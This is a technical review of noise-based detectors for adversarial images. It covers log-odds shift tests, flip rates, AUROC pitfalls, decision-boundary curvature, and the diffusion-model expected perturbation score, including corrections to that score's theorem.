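# Detecting adversarial inputs with random noise: what expected-perturbation and random-perturbation scores can and cannot separate

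## Adversarial inputs, noisy copies and how a detector is judged

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. Any other input is a natural input, even if the model gets it wrong. Researchers have responded partly by building models that are harder to fool and partly by building detectors, which pick out adversarial inputs so that a system can refuse them. One family of detectors makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and measures how the model responds. Researchers hope that noise will change the model's label more readily for an adversarial input than for a natural one.

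The standard example of an adversarial input is a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to the photograph, and the classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with both labels. The pattern changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and people cannot see the difference.

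Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect by considering a quantity inside the model that is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*. An attacker who changes every pixel by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by ε·*m*·*n*. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size does not shift the sum on average, because its upward and downward pushes cancel. This difference makes noise worth trying as a test for adversarial inputs.

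### What the attacker may change

Experiments limit the attacker to a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed under a stated norm. Most papers use the L∞ or L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

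The two norms permit different changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, on a scale where 1 is full brightness, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. An L2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker change three values from zero to full brightness and leave the rest alone.

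Both norms are conventions. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that the convention rests on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter the true class. They point out that for malware the size of the change may not matter at all, as long as the altered program still does its harm.

Four attacks recur in the experiments on detectors. Several of them use the classifier's loss, which training reduces and which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.

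- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper, aims to raise the loss as far as one step within the L∞ budget will take it.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) aims for the highest loss anywhere within the budget, by many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that it is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be.
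- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, aims for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants.
- AutoAttack aims to give every defence the same minimum test, with four different attacks and no settings to tune by hand.

The choice of attack strongly affects the results of an evaluation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and found that accuracy under attack was below the published figure in all but two cases. FGSM is a weak attack, so a detector that catches only FGSM inputs has limited value. Carlini and colleagues advise against using FGSM as the only test.

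### Logits, log-odds and the decision boundary

A classifier ends in a row of raw scores called logits, one for each class, and the label it gives is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The log-odds of two classes is the difference between their logits. In the notation of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, the log-odds of class *z* against class *y* for an input *x* is

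f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x),

which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If *y* is the label the classifier gives, the log-odds of every other class against it is negative. Where one of them reaches zero, two classes tie for first place, and the inputs at which this happens make up the decision boundary. An attack on a classifier is a short trip across that boundary.

As an invented example, suppose the natural panda photograph has a logit of 9.0 for "panda" and 6.0 for "gibbon". The log-odds of gibbon against panda is −3.0, which makes gibbon about a twentieth as probable as panda. The attacker's version has logits of 6.5 for "panda" and 8.0 for "gibbon", so the label is now "gibbon" and the log-odds of panda against gibbon is −1.5.

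### Two ways to read the noisy copies

A noisy copy is the input with fresh random noise added. A single draw of noise may push the input in an unusual direction, so detectors make several copies and average or count the results. Roth and colleagues describe this as using noise "as a probing instrument". The noise only has to affect natural and adversarial inputs differently, and does not have to restore the correct label.

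The most direct approach is to measure the classifier's output. Suppose the average logits over many noisy copies of the attacked panda are 7.0 for "panda" and 7.6 for "gibbon". The label is still wrong, but the log-odds of panda has risen from −1.5 to −0.6. If the same noise shifts the log-odds of natural photographs by only about 0.1, a rise of 0.9 is suspicious, and the log-odds test of Roth and colleagues flags inputs for this reason. A random-perturbation score is any number that summarises how a classifier's outputs change across noisy copies of one input. The share of copies that get a new label is a cruder example.

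The other approach does not use the classifier. Only a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays look like photographs, so we can define a probability density that is high near natural images and almost zero elsewhere. The gradient of the logarithm of this density, which we call the density gradient, is a vector pointing in the direction that makes an input more typical of natural data fastest. It has one component for each pixel value in the image, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. We can't write down the density itself, but a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, provides an estimate of the density gradient for noisy images at each noise level. Statisticians call this gradient the "score", which can be confusing because many other scores in this field are single numbers. *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation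 Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the expected perturbation score (EPS) as the average of these vectors over several noise levels.

A detector can use the classifier's outputs, which bear directly on the disputed label but come from the model that the attacker has fooled. A diffusion model's density gradient does not depend on that classifier, so one detector based on it could in principle guard many classifiers. However, the gradient contains no information about whether the label changed, so the detector would miss an alteration that fools the classifier but leaves the image just as typical of natural data.

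### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

A detector gives each input a score, higher for more suspicious inputs, and flags every input whose score is above some threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of natural inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither is very informative without the other.

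Designers can set the threshold using natural inputs alone. Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), set it to reject at most 1% of the natural images that the classifier gets right. Roth and colleagues also aim for 1%. Even 1% is high where attacks are rare, because false alarms may then outnumber real ones.

Many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random natural one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is a convenient summary, but it can hide most of what a user would want to know about a detector.

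Suppose two hypothetical detectors each score 1,000 natural and 1,000 adversarial images. Detector A ranks 100 of the adversarial images above every natural one. It ranks the other 900 above 950 of the natural images but below the other 50, which are perhaps blurred or cluttered photographs that react strongly to any noise. Its AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955. Detector B ranks 910 adversarial images above every natural one and scatters the other 90 at random among the natural images. Its AUROC is 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.955, the same as detector A's.

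| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 100% | 91% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 10% | 91% |

If detector A may flag at most 1% of natural images, it can flag only ten. Its threshold must then fall within the range of scores of the 50 awkward photographs, and it misses the 900 adversarial images that score below that threshold.

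This happens because AUROC averages over every false alarm rate, including rates no one would accept. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, where the task is to guess whether a given record was in a model's training data but the statistics are the same. They note that more than half of the score can come from false alarm rates above 50%.

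Real detectors show the same gap. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a second network to check a classifier's predictions and then attack the pair with full knowledge of both. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the AUROC is 0.791 and the detection rate at 1% false alarms is 21.5%. Against a CW-style attack on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the AUROC is 0.715 and the detection rate is 1.6%. At 5% false alarms, the detector catches only 2.4% of adversarial images, fewer than the 5% that random flagging would catch, even though its AUROC is well above chance.

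A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 could still detect no adversarial images at a 1% false alarm rate, because the missing 0.01 of area could all lie below that rate. An AUROC of 0.999 guarantees a detection rate of at least 90% there, on the images in the test. This matters when comparing the two main detectors, because Roth and colleagues report detection and false alarm rates while Zhang and colleagues report AUROC. Zhang and colleagues use 500 natural and 500 adversarial images, so a 1% false alarm rate corresponds to only five natural images, and a few unusual ones could change the detection rate at that threshold substantially.

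### Fixed attacks and informed attackers

All these figures depend on who made the adversarial inputs. In a fixed attack, the attacker tries only to fool the classifier, and the experimenter then checks whether the detector flags the input. An informed attacker knows the detector and looks for an input that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. Some attackers fall between these two. The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) includes one who knows the type of detector in use but not its details.

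Zhang and colleagues list AutoAttack among "adaptive" attacks, which can be misleading. AutoAttack adjusts its step sizes to the classifier as it runs, but it doesn't take the detector into account, so it is a fixed attack unless someone rewrites its objective.

An experiment with a fixed attack measures the share of that attack's inputs that the detector flags. An informed attacker needs only one input, within the budget around a given natural input, that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through. The budget allows an enormous number of candidates, and PGD returns one of them, chosen only for high loss. A detector could therefore flag 99% of PGD inputs even if every image in the test set had a nearby input that fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

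Random noise makes an informed attacker's job harder but not impossible. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep its fresh random draws secret, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. An attacker who cannot predict the particular noise can still make noisy copies of each candidate input, as the detector does, and search for one that passes on average.

According to the same guide, there is no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. This seems right for security, because a detector's design rarely stays secret for long. But if the question is only whether noise reveals anything about an input, fixed attacks are still the natural place to start, because a detector that misses them has no signal for an informed attacker to suppress. Either kind of experiment can show decisively that a detector fails, but neither can show decisively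 that it works. Success against a fixed attack is not decisive, and an informed attack may fail only because the attacker did not search well enough.

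## Theory: how noise changes a classifier's output

The effect of noise on a classifier's output depends on how far the log-odds near the input are from zero, how steeply they change, and how they curve. Random-perturbation scores differ in which of these properties they measure, so one score can detect an adversarial input that another misses.

### The average shift and the spread

Let h(x) be the log-odds of some other class against the predicted class. The margin m = −h(x) is the amount by which h would have to rise to change the label. Let η be Gaussian noise with *d* independent components, one for each pixel value, each with standard deviation σ. For a smooth h, the second-order Taylor expansion is

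h(x + η) ≈ h(x) + ∇h·η + ½ ηᵀHη.

The gradient ∇h lists the *d* slopes of h at x, and the Hessian H is the *d* × *d* table of its second derivatives. Averaging over the noise removes the linear term, because η and −η are equally likely. It also removes the off-diagonal entries of H, because the noise components are independent. Each diagonal entry remains, multiplied by σ²/2, so

average shift ≈ (σ²/2)·Δh,

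where the Laplacian Δh is the sum of the diagonal entries. The variance of the log-odds across noisy copies is about σ²‖∇h‖², plus a term of order σ⁴ that depends on H.

If h is linear around x, the Laplacian is zero and so is the average shift, however close x is to the boundary. Even if an adversarial input is just inside the wrong class, its average log-odds under noise equal its log-odds without noise, so a test of the average has no power to detect it. The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues therefore relies on curvature.

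The expansion needs some care, because noise that is small in each pixel is not small overall. With σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, the noise vector has a length of about 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54. Many networks are also piecewise linear, so their Laplacian is zero almost everywhere and all the bending happens at kinks. An exact formula covers both problems:

average shift = ½ ∫₀^{σ²} E[Δh(x + √s·g)] ds,

where g is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and the kinks count as concentrated curvature. The curvature that matters is thus an average over the whole region that the noise reaches, and a measurement at x alone may miss it.

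### How often noise changes the label

Suppose there are two classes and h is linear. Then ∇h·η is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖∇h‖, and the label flips when it exceeds m. The share of noisy copies that flip is

flip rate = Φ(−m / (σ‖∇h‖)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Since m/‖∇h‖ is the distance r from x to the boundary, the flip rate is simply Φ(−r/σ).

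If the margin is 2 and the gradient has length 10, the boundary is at distance 0.2. Noise with σ = 0.1 then changes the label of Φ(−2), or 2.3%, of the noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, these copies lie almost 28 times as far from the image as the boundary does, but most keep their label because only the component of the noise along the gradient matters, and its standard deviation is σ regardless of the number of pixels.

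Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) extend the formula to many classes in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*. A noisy copy may cross several boundaries at once, so adding up the pairwise flip rates would count some copies more than once. Their formula instead uses a multivariate normal distribution whose correlations come from the angles between the boundaries. It is exact for linear models. For networks, they replace each log-odds with a linear approximation, whose error grows with σ and with curvature. They also show that the noise need not be Gaussian, because in high dimensions the sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian. This is useful here because Roth and colleagues mix uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian noise.

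Curvature also changes the flip rate. When many directions each contribute a little to the quadratic term, that term is nearly the same for every noisy copy, so it shifts the whole distribution of log-odds by its average, b. The flip rate is then roughly Φ((b − m)/(σ‖∇h‖)). In the example above, a shift of 1 towards the other class would raise the flip rate from 2.3% to 16%. The approximation fails if a few sharply curved directions dominate.

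### Why noise the size of an attack does so little

On a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 typically has length 1.74, the same as an attack that changes every value by 8/255. For the image in the example, this noise typically changes the log-odds by about 0.31, but a flip requires a change of 2. The flip rate is therefore Φ(−6.4), or about one noisy copy in ten billion. A change of the same length along the gradient would move the log-odds by 17.4, which is √3072, or about 55, times as much.

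Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived this factor of √*d* for linear classifiers. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, obtained it for other kinds of noise and for boundaries that are only locally flat. The best evidence for real networks comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*. They measured the smallest change that altered the label within a random subspace with *k* of the *d* dimensions. If the boundary is flat, this change should be √(*d*/*k*) times as long as the smallest change in any direction. For four networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with *k* between a quarter and a hundredth of *d*, the average length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length.

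Pure noise corresponds to *k* = 1, which is well outside that range. In this case, their theorem requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5*d* times the distance to the boundary. With *d* = 3072 and a distance of 0.2, the radius must be more than 3,000. The measurements make the √*d* rule credible as an approximation, but they do not show that networks' decision boundaries are as flat as the theorem requires.

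The contrast between noise and attacks also depends on the data lying some distance from the boundary. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) constructs a case in which the typical distance to a linear boundary approaches zero as the dimension grows, and the contrast disappears.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that one gradient step is usually enough to change the label in convolutional networks with random weights. The step has length of order ‖x‖/√*d*, which is essentially the shortest possible. Part of the proof is that the gradient hardly changes over a ball large enough to contain the adversarial input. The theorem covers only untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, so it does not describe deployed classifiers. It does show that a network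 can be easy to attack while its log-odds are close to linear over the length of the attack, so the existence of adversarial inputs alone gives no reason to expect an average shift under noise.

### From errors in noise to adversarial distance

The flip-rate formula also works backwards. If a share μ of the noisy copies of a correctly classified image are errors, and the boundary is flat, then the nearest error lies at distance

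r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. The classifier with adversarial training, which learns from attacked images, departed most from this line, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

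In one of their examples, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The flat-boundary formula predicts that the nearest image labelled "miniature poodle" is at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an image labelled "indri" at only 0.024. The rate at which noise produces one wrong class therefore helps estimate the distance to that class, but another wrong class may be much closer.

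Another result in the same paper makes no assumption about the model. If the model misclassifies a share μ < ½ of noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that, for a given error rate, the copies are farthest from the errors when the boundary is flat. The five classifiers that Ford and colleagues measured were close to this limit.

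Adversarial inputs lie about as close to natural images as the classifier's error rate on noisy images implies. It is normal for a natural image to be close to a decision boundary, so a detector cannot treat closeness alone as a sign of tampering.

### Which way the boundary bends

Curvature is what remains for a test of the average. The curvature of a surface on which h is constant, along a unit direction v within that surface, is vᵀHv/‖∇h‖. Writing κ̄ for the mean over all *d* − 1 such directions,

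Δh = (*d* − 1)·‖∇h‖·κ̄ + (second derivative of h along the gradient).

The log-odds test is therefore largely a test of mean curvature, weighted by steepness. Very little curvature is enough to produce a noticeable shift. With σ = 0.1, a gradient of length 10 and 3,072 pixel values, a mean curvature of 0.0065 gives an average shift of 1, as large as the spread between noisy copies. A boundary 0.2 away with this curvature would look flat, since its radius of curvature is about 150, but the small effects add up over 3,071 directions. If the boundary met the 2016 theorem's condition for pure noise, curvature could contribute a shift of at most 0.05.

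*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundary at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two small networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions, and curvature in the few curved directions tended to have the same sign. The mean curvature usually had one sign near natural images (94% to 97% of points) and the opposite sign near adversarial ones (93% to 96%).

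The paper's text and table contradict each other on the sign of the curvature, but its detection algorithm shows which sign is correct. The algorithm subtracts the predicted class's logit from every other class's logit, as h does here, and flags an input whose mean curvature is high. It then takes the class with the highest positive curvature as the true one. On ImageNet this recovered the true label for 92% of adversarial images with GoogLeNet, 88% with CaffeNet and 74% with VGG-19, which would be unlikely if the sign were reversed. So h tends to curve upward at adversarial inputs, and noise should raise the log-odds of the true class there, as Roth and colleagues observe.

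The opposite signs come from the same surface. Near the boundary, the true class's logit minus the wrong class's logit curves upward. On the natural side, the true class is predicted, so h is the negative of this difference and curves downward. The wrong class's region forms a blunt bump pointing at the natural image. From a point just inside the bump, sideways steps in most directions lead back towards the true class, which is consistent with the "adversarial cones" of Roth and colleagues.

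The newest measurements broadly agree. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) derive a method that they argue corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates. They find that the boundary between a test image and its adversarial version is more curved than the boundary between two test images. In ordinarily trained networks, mean curvature near natural images tends to be negative. They describe negative curvature as "bowing outward", which could mean that the boundary bends around the image or away from it. But they add that at the nearest boundary point, positive curvature requires a radius larger than the distance to the boundary, and only a boundary that wraps around the image has this limit. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) likewise uses positive curvature to bound the distance from an image to the boundary.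 Negative curvature should then mean that the boundary bends away from the image, as the surface of the bump does.

This is only a tendency, because Paiton and colleagues find curvature of both signs at every boundary point. They also find much more curvature in the directions that attacks use than in random ones. Noise mostly samples the flatter directions, and the average shift is large only because there are so many of these directions.

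Adversarial training flattens the boundary, according to the same measurements. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) had already found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training sharply reduces the curvature of the loss and makes the network behave more linearly. The theory therefore predicts that the log-odds test will have less signal on an adversarially trained classifier.

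### What each summary statistic measures

The table gives the leading behaviour of five scores for small noise and *n* copies. All rows except the second assume two classes, where p is the probability of one class and q is the flip rate.

| Score | Local quantity | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds shift | (σ²/2)·Δh: curvature and steepness | σ‖∇h‖/√n |
| Largest standardised shift | The same, for the class whose shift is most unusual | As above, divided by the natural spread for that pair of classes |
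| Variance of the log-odds | σ²‖∇h‖²: steepness | About √(2/n) of its value |
| Average L1 change in probabilities | 1.6·p(1 − p)·σ‖∇h‖: steepness and uncertainty | About 0.76/√n of its value |
| Flip rate | Φ(−r/σ): distance to the boundary | √(q(1 − q)/n) |

Roth and colleagues use the largest standardised shift as their statistic. For each predicted class y and alternative z, they measure how noise shifts the log-odds for natural inputs, and record the mean and standard deviation. They then standardise a new input's shift by subtracting this mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and compare the result with a threshold for that pair of classes. The test flags the input if the standardised shift for any alternative exceeds its threshold. Standardising is important because the log-odds for some pairs, such as cats and dogs, may shift under noise even for natural images.

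The L1 change is the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses it as one of its tests. It is insensitive when the classifier is very confident, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero and a moderate change in the logits barely changes the probabilities. An adversarial input can still score highly if noise completely undoes the attack, because the probability then falls by a large amount. Yu and colleagues note that pushing an attack to extreme confidence can make it easier to detect for this reason.

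Variance has a different weakness because it depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit leaves all the labels unchanged, with or without noise, but quadruples the variance. A high variance may therefore only mean that the classifier's logits are steep around that input. This rescaling changes neither the flip rate nor the entropy of the noisy copies' labels, which measures how evenly the labels spread over the classes. With two classes and a flip rate below one half, the entropy ranks inputs exactly as the flip rate does.

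### How many noisy copies a test needs

In the running example, with σ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 10, the log-odds of a single noisy copy has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 256 copies, the number that Roth and colleagues draw for each kind and size of noise, reduces the error to about 0.06. This is small enough to detect a shift of 1 easily, but a shift of 0.1 is hard to detect. Sampling error is a bigger problem when the score is the largest shift over many classes, because some class will look unusual by chance. With 999 independent alternatives, the largest standardised sampling error would average about 3.2. Real log-odds are correlated, so this figure is only a rough guide. Thresholds set with the same number of copies account for the effect, but they raise the shift needed for detection.

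Most of this error comes from the linear term, which carries no information about the average. Drawing the noise in opposite pairs removes it exactly, because

h(x + η) + h(x − η) − 2h(x) ≈ ηᵀHη.

The 2017 detector of Fawzi and colleagues avoids the linear term in another way, by computing second derivatives along random directions.

Counting flips is harder because they are rare. With a flip rate of 2.3%, there is a one in ten chance that 100 copies will include no flips. Han and colleagues found that small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 needed around 10,000 copies per image before the estimate settled. (Randomized smoothing, which labels an input by a vote among its noisy copies, has the same problem.) Their alternative needs only about five copies. It averages the log-odds and its gradient over the copies and puts the results into the flip-rate formula. It can also rank images whose flip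 rates are far too small to count, but it relies on the linear approximation being good.

### When the scores separate natural and adversarial inputs

Four hypothetical inputs illustrate what each score can detect. All have two classes and the same steepness, σ‖∇h‖ = 1, so they have the same log-odds variance and can't be distinguished by it.

| Input | Margin | Average shift | Flip rate | L1 change |
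|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, locally flat | 4 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.04 |
| Adversarial, just across a flat boundary | 0.5 | 0 | 31% | 0.34 |
| Adversarial, farther in, curving towards the true class | 6 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.05 |
| Adversarial, deep inside the wrong class, locally flat | 8 | 0 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.001 |

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes produces an input like the one in the second row. It can be detected within a few dozen noisy copies from the flip rate or the L1 change, but not from the average shift. In the third row, the average shift is obvious, but the flip rate is the same as for the natural image.

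The measurements of Roth and colleagues look more like the third row. On CIFAR-10, PGD inputs were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, while natural images were 0.27 from it. If the boundary were flat, noise would flip the labels of natural images more often, and a detector based on flips would rank the two groups in the wrong order. Closeness to the boundary therefore does not explain why their test works. Noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other alternative, but generally not enough to restore the label. A large margin combined with upward curvature would produce this result.

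Curvature is local, so a stronger attack can move an input out of the curved region. In the 2017 experiments of Fawzi and colleagues, multiplying the perturbations by 2 and then by 5 made them harder to detect. The last row of the table shows the limiting case, where noise affects the adversarial input less than the natural image. In that row, every score that varies in the table is either the same for both inputs or makes the adversarial input look less suspicious.

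An attacker who knows about the detector can aim for such a point. Yu and colleagues describe an attack that includes the effect of noise in its objective, which drives the image far into the wrong class. They argue that this makes the image detectable in another way, because natural images are stable under noise but close to a boundary in some direction. Their detector therefore also counts the gradient steps needed to change the label, and treats an input that needs too many as suspicious.

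## Theory: what the expected perturbation score measures

A strong attack can push an input so deep into the wrong class that noise barely changes the classifier's outputs. The expected perturbation score (EPS) avoids this problem because it does not use the classifier. It averages density gradients estimated by a diffusion model, and an attack should change these gradients.

### How a diffusion model estimates the density gradient

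Adding noise makes the density gradient possible to learn. Take a natural image y, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and call the result x. The density of noisy images at x is

p_σ(x) = ∫ N(x; y, σ²I) p(y) dy,

where p(y) is the density of natural images and N(x; y, σ²I) is the density of the noise that turns y into x. Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to x multiplies it by (y − x)/σ². Dividing by p_σ(x) then gives an average over all the natural images that could have produced x:

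∇ log p_σ(x) = (E[y | x] − x)/σ².

The term E[y | x] is also the guess at the original image with the smallest expected squared error. A diffusion model is trained to make this guess from noisy images, by adjusting its weights to bring its output D(x, σ) closer to the originals. The estimated gradient is therefore (D(x, σ) − x)/σ², as in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2024). If the model lowers a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.48 at σ = 0.1, the gradient for that value is −0.02/0.01 = −2.

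Dividing by σ² amplifies the model's errors when the noise level is small. An error of 0.001 in the model's estimate changes the gradient by 0.1 at σ = 0.1, but by 10 at σ = 0.01.

The method also depends on the model not fitting its training images perfectly. Wang and Vastola show that for a finite training set, the exact solution's gradient points towards the nearest training image at very low noise, and grows without bound as the noise approaches zero. A detector using that gradient would flag every new photograph as suspicious. But at low noise, the gradients of trained networks are closer to those of a smooth density than to the exact solution's.

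### The length of the gradient

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, built a purifier that moves an image a few steps along the estimated gradient before classification, to try to undo any attack. They noticed that attacked images usually had longer gradients than natural ones. The exceptions were two attacks whose objectives included the output of the gradient network or of the whole purifier. They proposed detecting attacks by setting a threshold on gradient length.

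In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a batch of CIFAR-10 images with budgets from 0 to 8/255 and found that gradient length also increased with the budget.

A one-dimensional Gaussian density with mean μ and standard deviation s shows why this might happen. Its log-density gradient is −(x − μ)/s², whose magnitude grows in proportion to the distance from the mean. But a small gradient does not prove that an input is typical in general. Halfway between two equal clusters of data, the density can have a local minimum, where the gradient is zero.

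Zhang and colleagues found a more practical problem with the single gradient. On ImageNet, most natural images had shorter gradients than adversarial ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily at every noise level. How well they separated depended on the level, so Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradients over several levels.

### The definition of EPS and two ways to use it

The diffusion model in their method gradually shrinks an image while adding noise. At step t, the noisy copy of an input x is

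x_t = γ_t·x + σ_t·z,

where z is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, σ_t is the noise level and γ_t is a shrinking factor slightly below 1 at first. If p_t is the density of natural images after the same treatment, the EPS is

S(x) = E_t[∇ log p_t(x_t)],

with t uniform between 0 and a chosen last step T. The printed definition has x in place of x_t, but the proof and Zhang and colleagues' slides evaluate the gradient at the noisy copy.

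Their published code uses T = 20 for CIFAR-10 and T = 50 for ImageNet, out of 1,000 steps. With the CIFAR-10 model's usual settings, the noise grows from about 0.01 at the first step to 0.08 at the twentieth, for pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. The factor γ_t stays above 0.99. An attack with a budget of 4/255 can change each value by up to 0.031 on this scale, so the noise is comparable in size to the attack's changes.

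The simplest way to use EPS is to flag inputs for which the norm ‖S(x)‖ is large, but this discards the vector's direction. EPS-AD instead compares the vector with those of *n* natural images, by means of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD needs a kernel k(a, b), a function that measures how similar two vectors are. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖a − b‖²/2w²), where the bandwidth w sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For a test input y and natural images x₁, …, x_n, the squared MMD is

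MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(S(xᵢ), S(y)) + k(S(y), S(y)).

The first term does not depend on y, and with a Gaussian kernel the last term is always 1. Only the middle term varies, so the test flags inputs whose EPS has a low average similarity to the EPSs of natural inputs. EPS-AD itself uses a kernel trained on adversarial inputs, and this kernel can weight some patterns in the vector more than others.

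### Theorem 1 and its proof

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified world. They assume that natural data are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance s²I. In other words, every pixel value varies independently with the same standard deviation s. An attack adds a fixed vector δ. Writing v_t = γ_t²s² + σ_t², Theorem 1 has three parts:

1. For a natural input, S(x) is Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance σ_S²I, where σ_S² = E_t[1/v_t].
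2. For an adversarial input, S(x + δ) has the same covariance but mean −μ_S, where μ_S = E_t[δ/v_t].
3. The difference between the EPS of two independent natural inputs has mean 0 and covariance 2σ_S²I. Between a natural and an adversarial input, it has mean μ_S and the same covariance.

The proof starts at a single noise level. A noisy copy of a natural image is a sum of two Gaussians, so x_t has mean γ_t·μ and variance v_t in each component. The gradient of its log density is

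∇ log p_t(x_t) = −(x_t − γ_t·μ)/v_t,

which has mean zero and variance v_t/v_t² = 1/v_t. The proof then averages over t and takes the average of these variances as the variance of S(x). For the adversarial input, it adds δ to the noisy copy, which shifts the gradient by −δ/v_t. Averaging this shift gives the second part, and subtracting independent Gaussians gives the third.

Corollary 1 extends the result to MMD. For inputs x and x + δ that come from different natural images, the Gaussian kernel k(S(x), S(x + δ)) exceeds a value η exactly when the squared distance between the two vectors S(x) and S(x + δ) is below −2w²·ln η. Divided by 2σ_S², that squared distance follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared Gaussians whose means need not be zero. A larger shift μ_S makes a small distance less likely, so adversarial inputs tend to be less similar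 to natural ones and to have a larger MMD.

### Two corrections

The shift is missing a factor of γ_t, because the attacker alters the image before the detector shrinks it and adds noise. The noisy copy is therefore γ_t(x + δ) + σ_t·z, and the gradient shifts by −γ_t·δ/v_t. The missing factor hardly matters for CIFAR-10 at T = 20, where γ_t is above 0.99.

The variance needs a bigger correction, because the variance of an average is not the average of the variances. Substituting the formula for x_t splits the gradient into two parts:

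∇ log p_t(x_t) = −γ_t(x − μ)/v_t − σ_t·z/v_t.

The second part comes from the added noise, which is fresh for each copy and averages out. The first part comes from the image, which is the same in every copy, so no amount of averaging removes it. In the limit of many copies,

S(x) = −a(x − μ), where a = E_t[γ_t/v_t].

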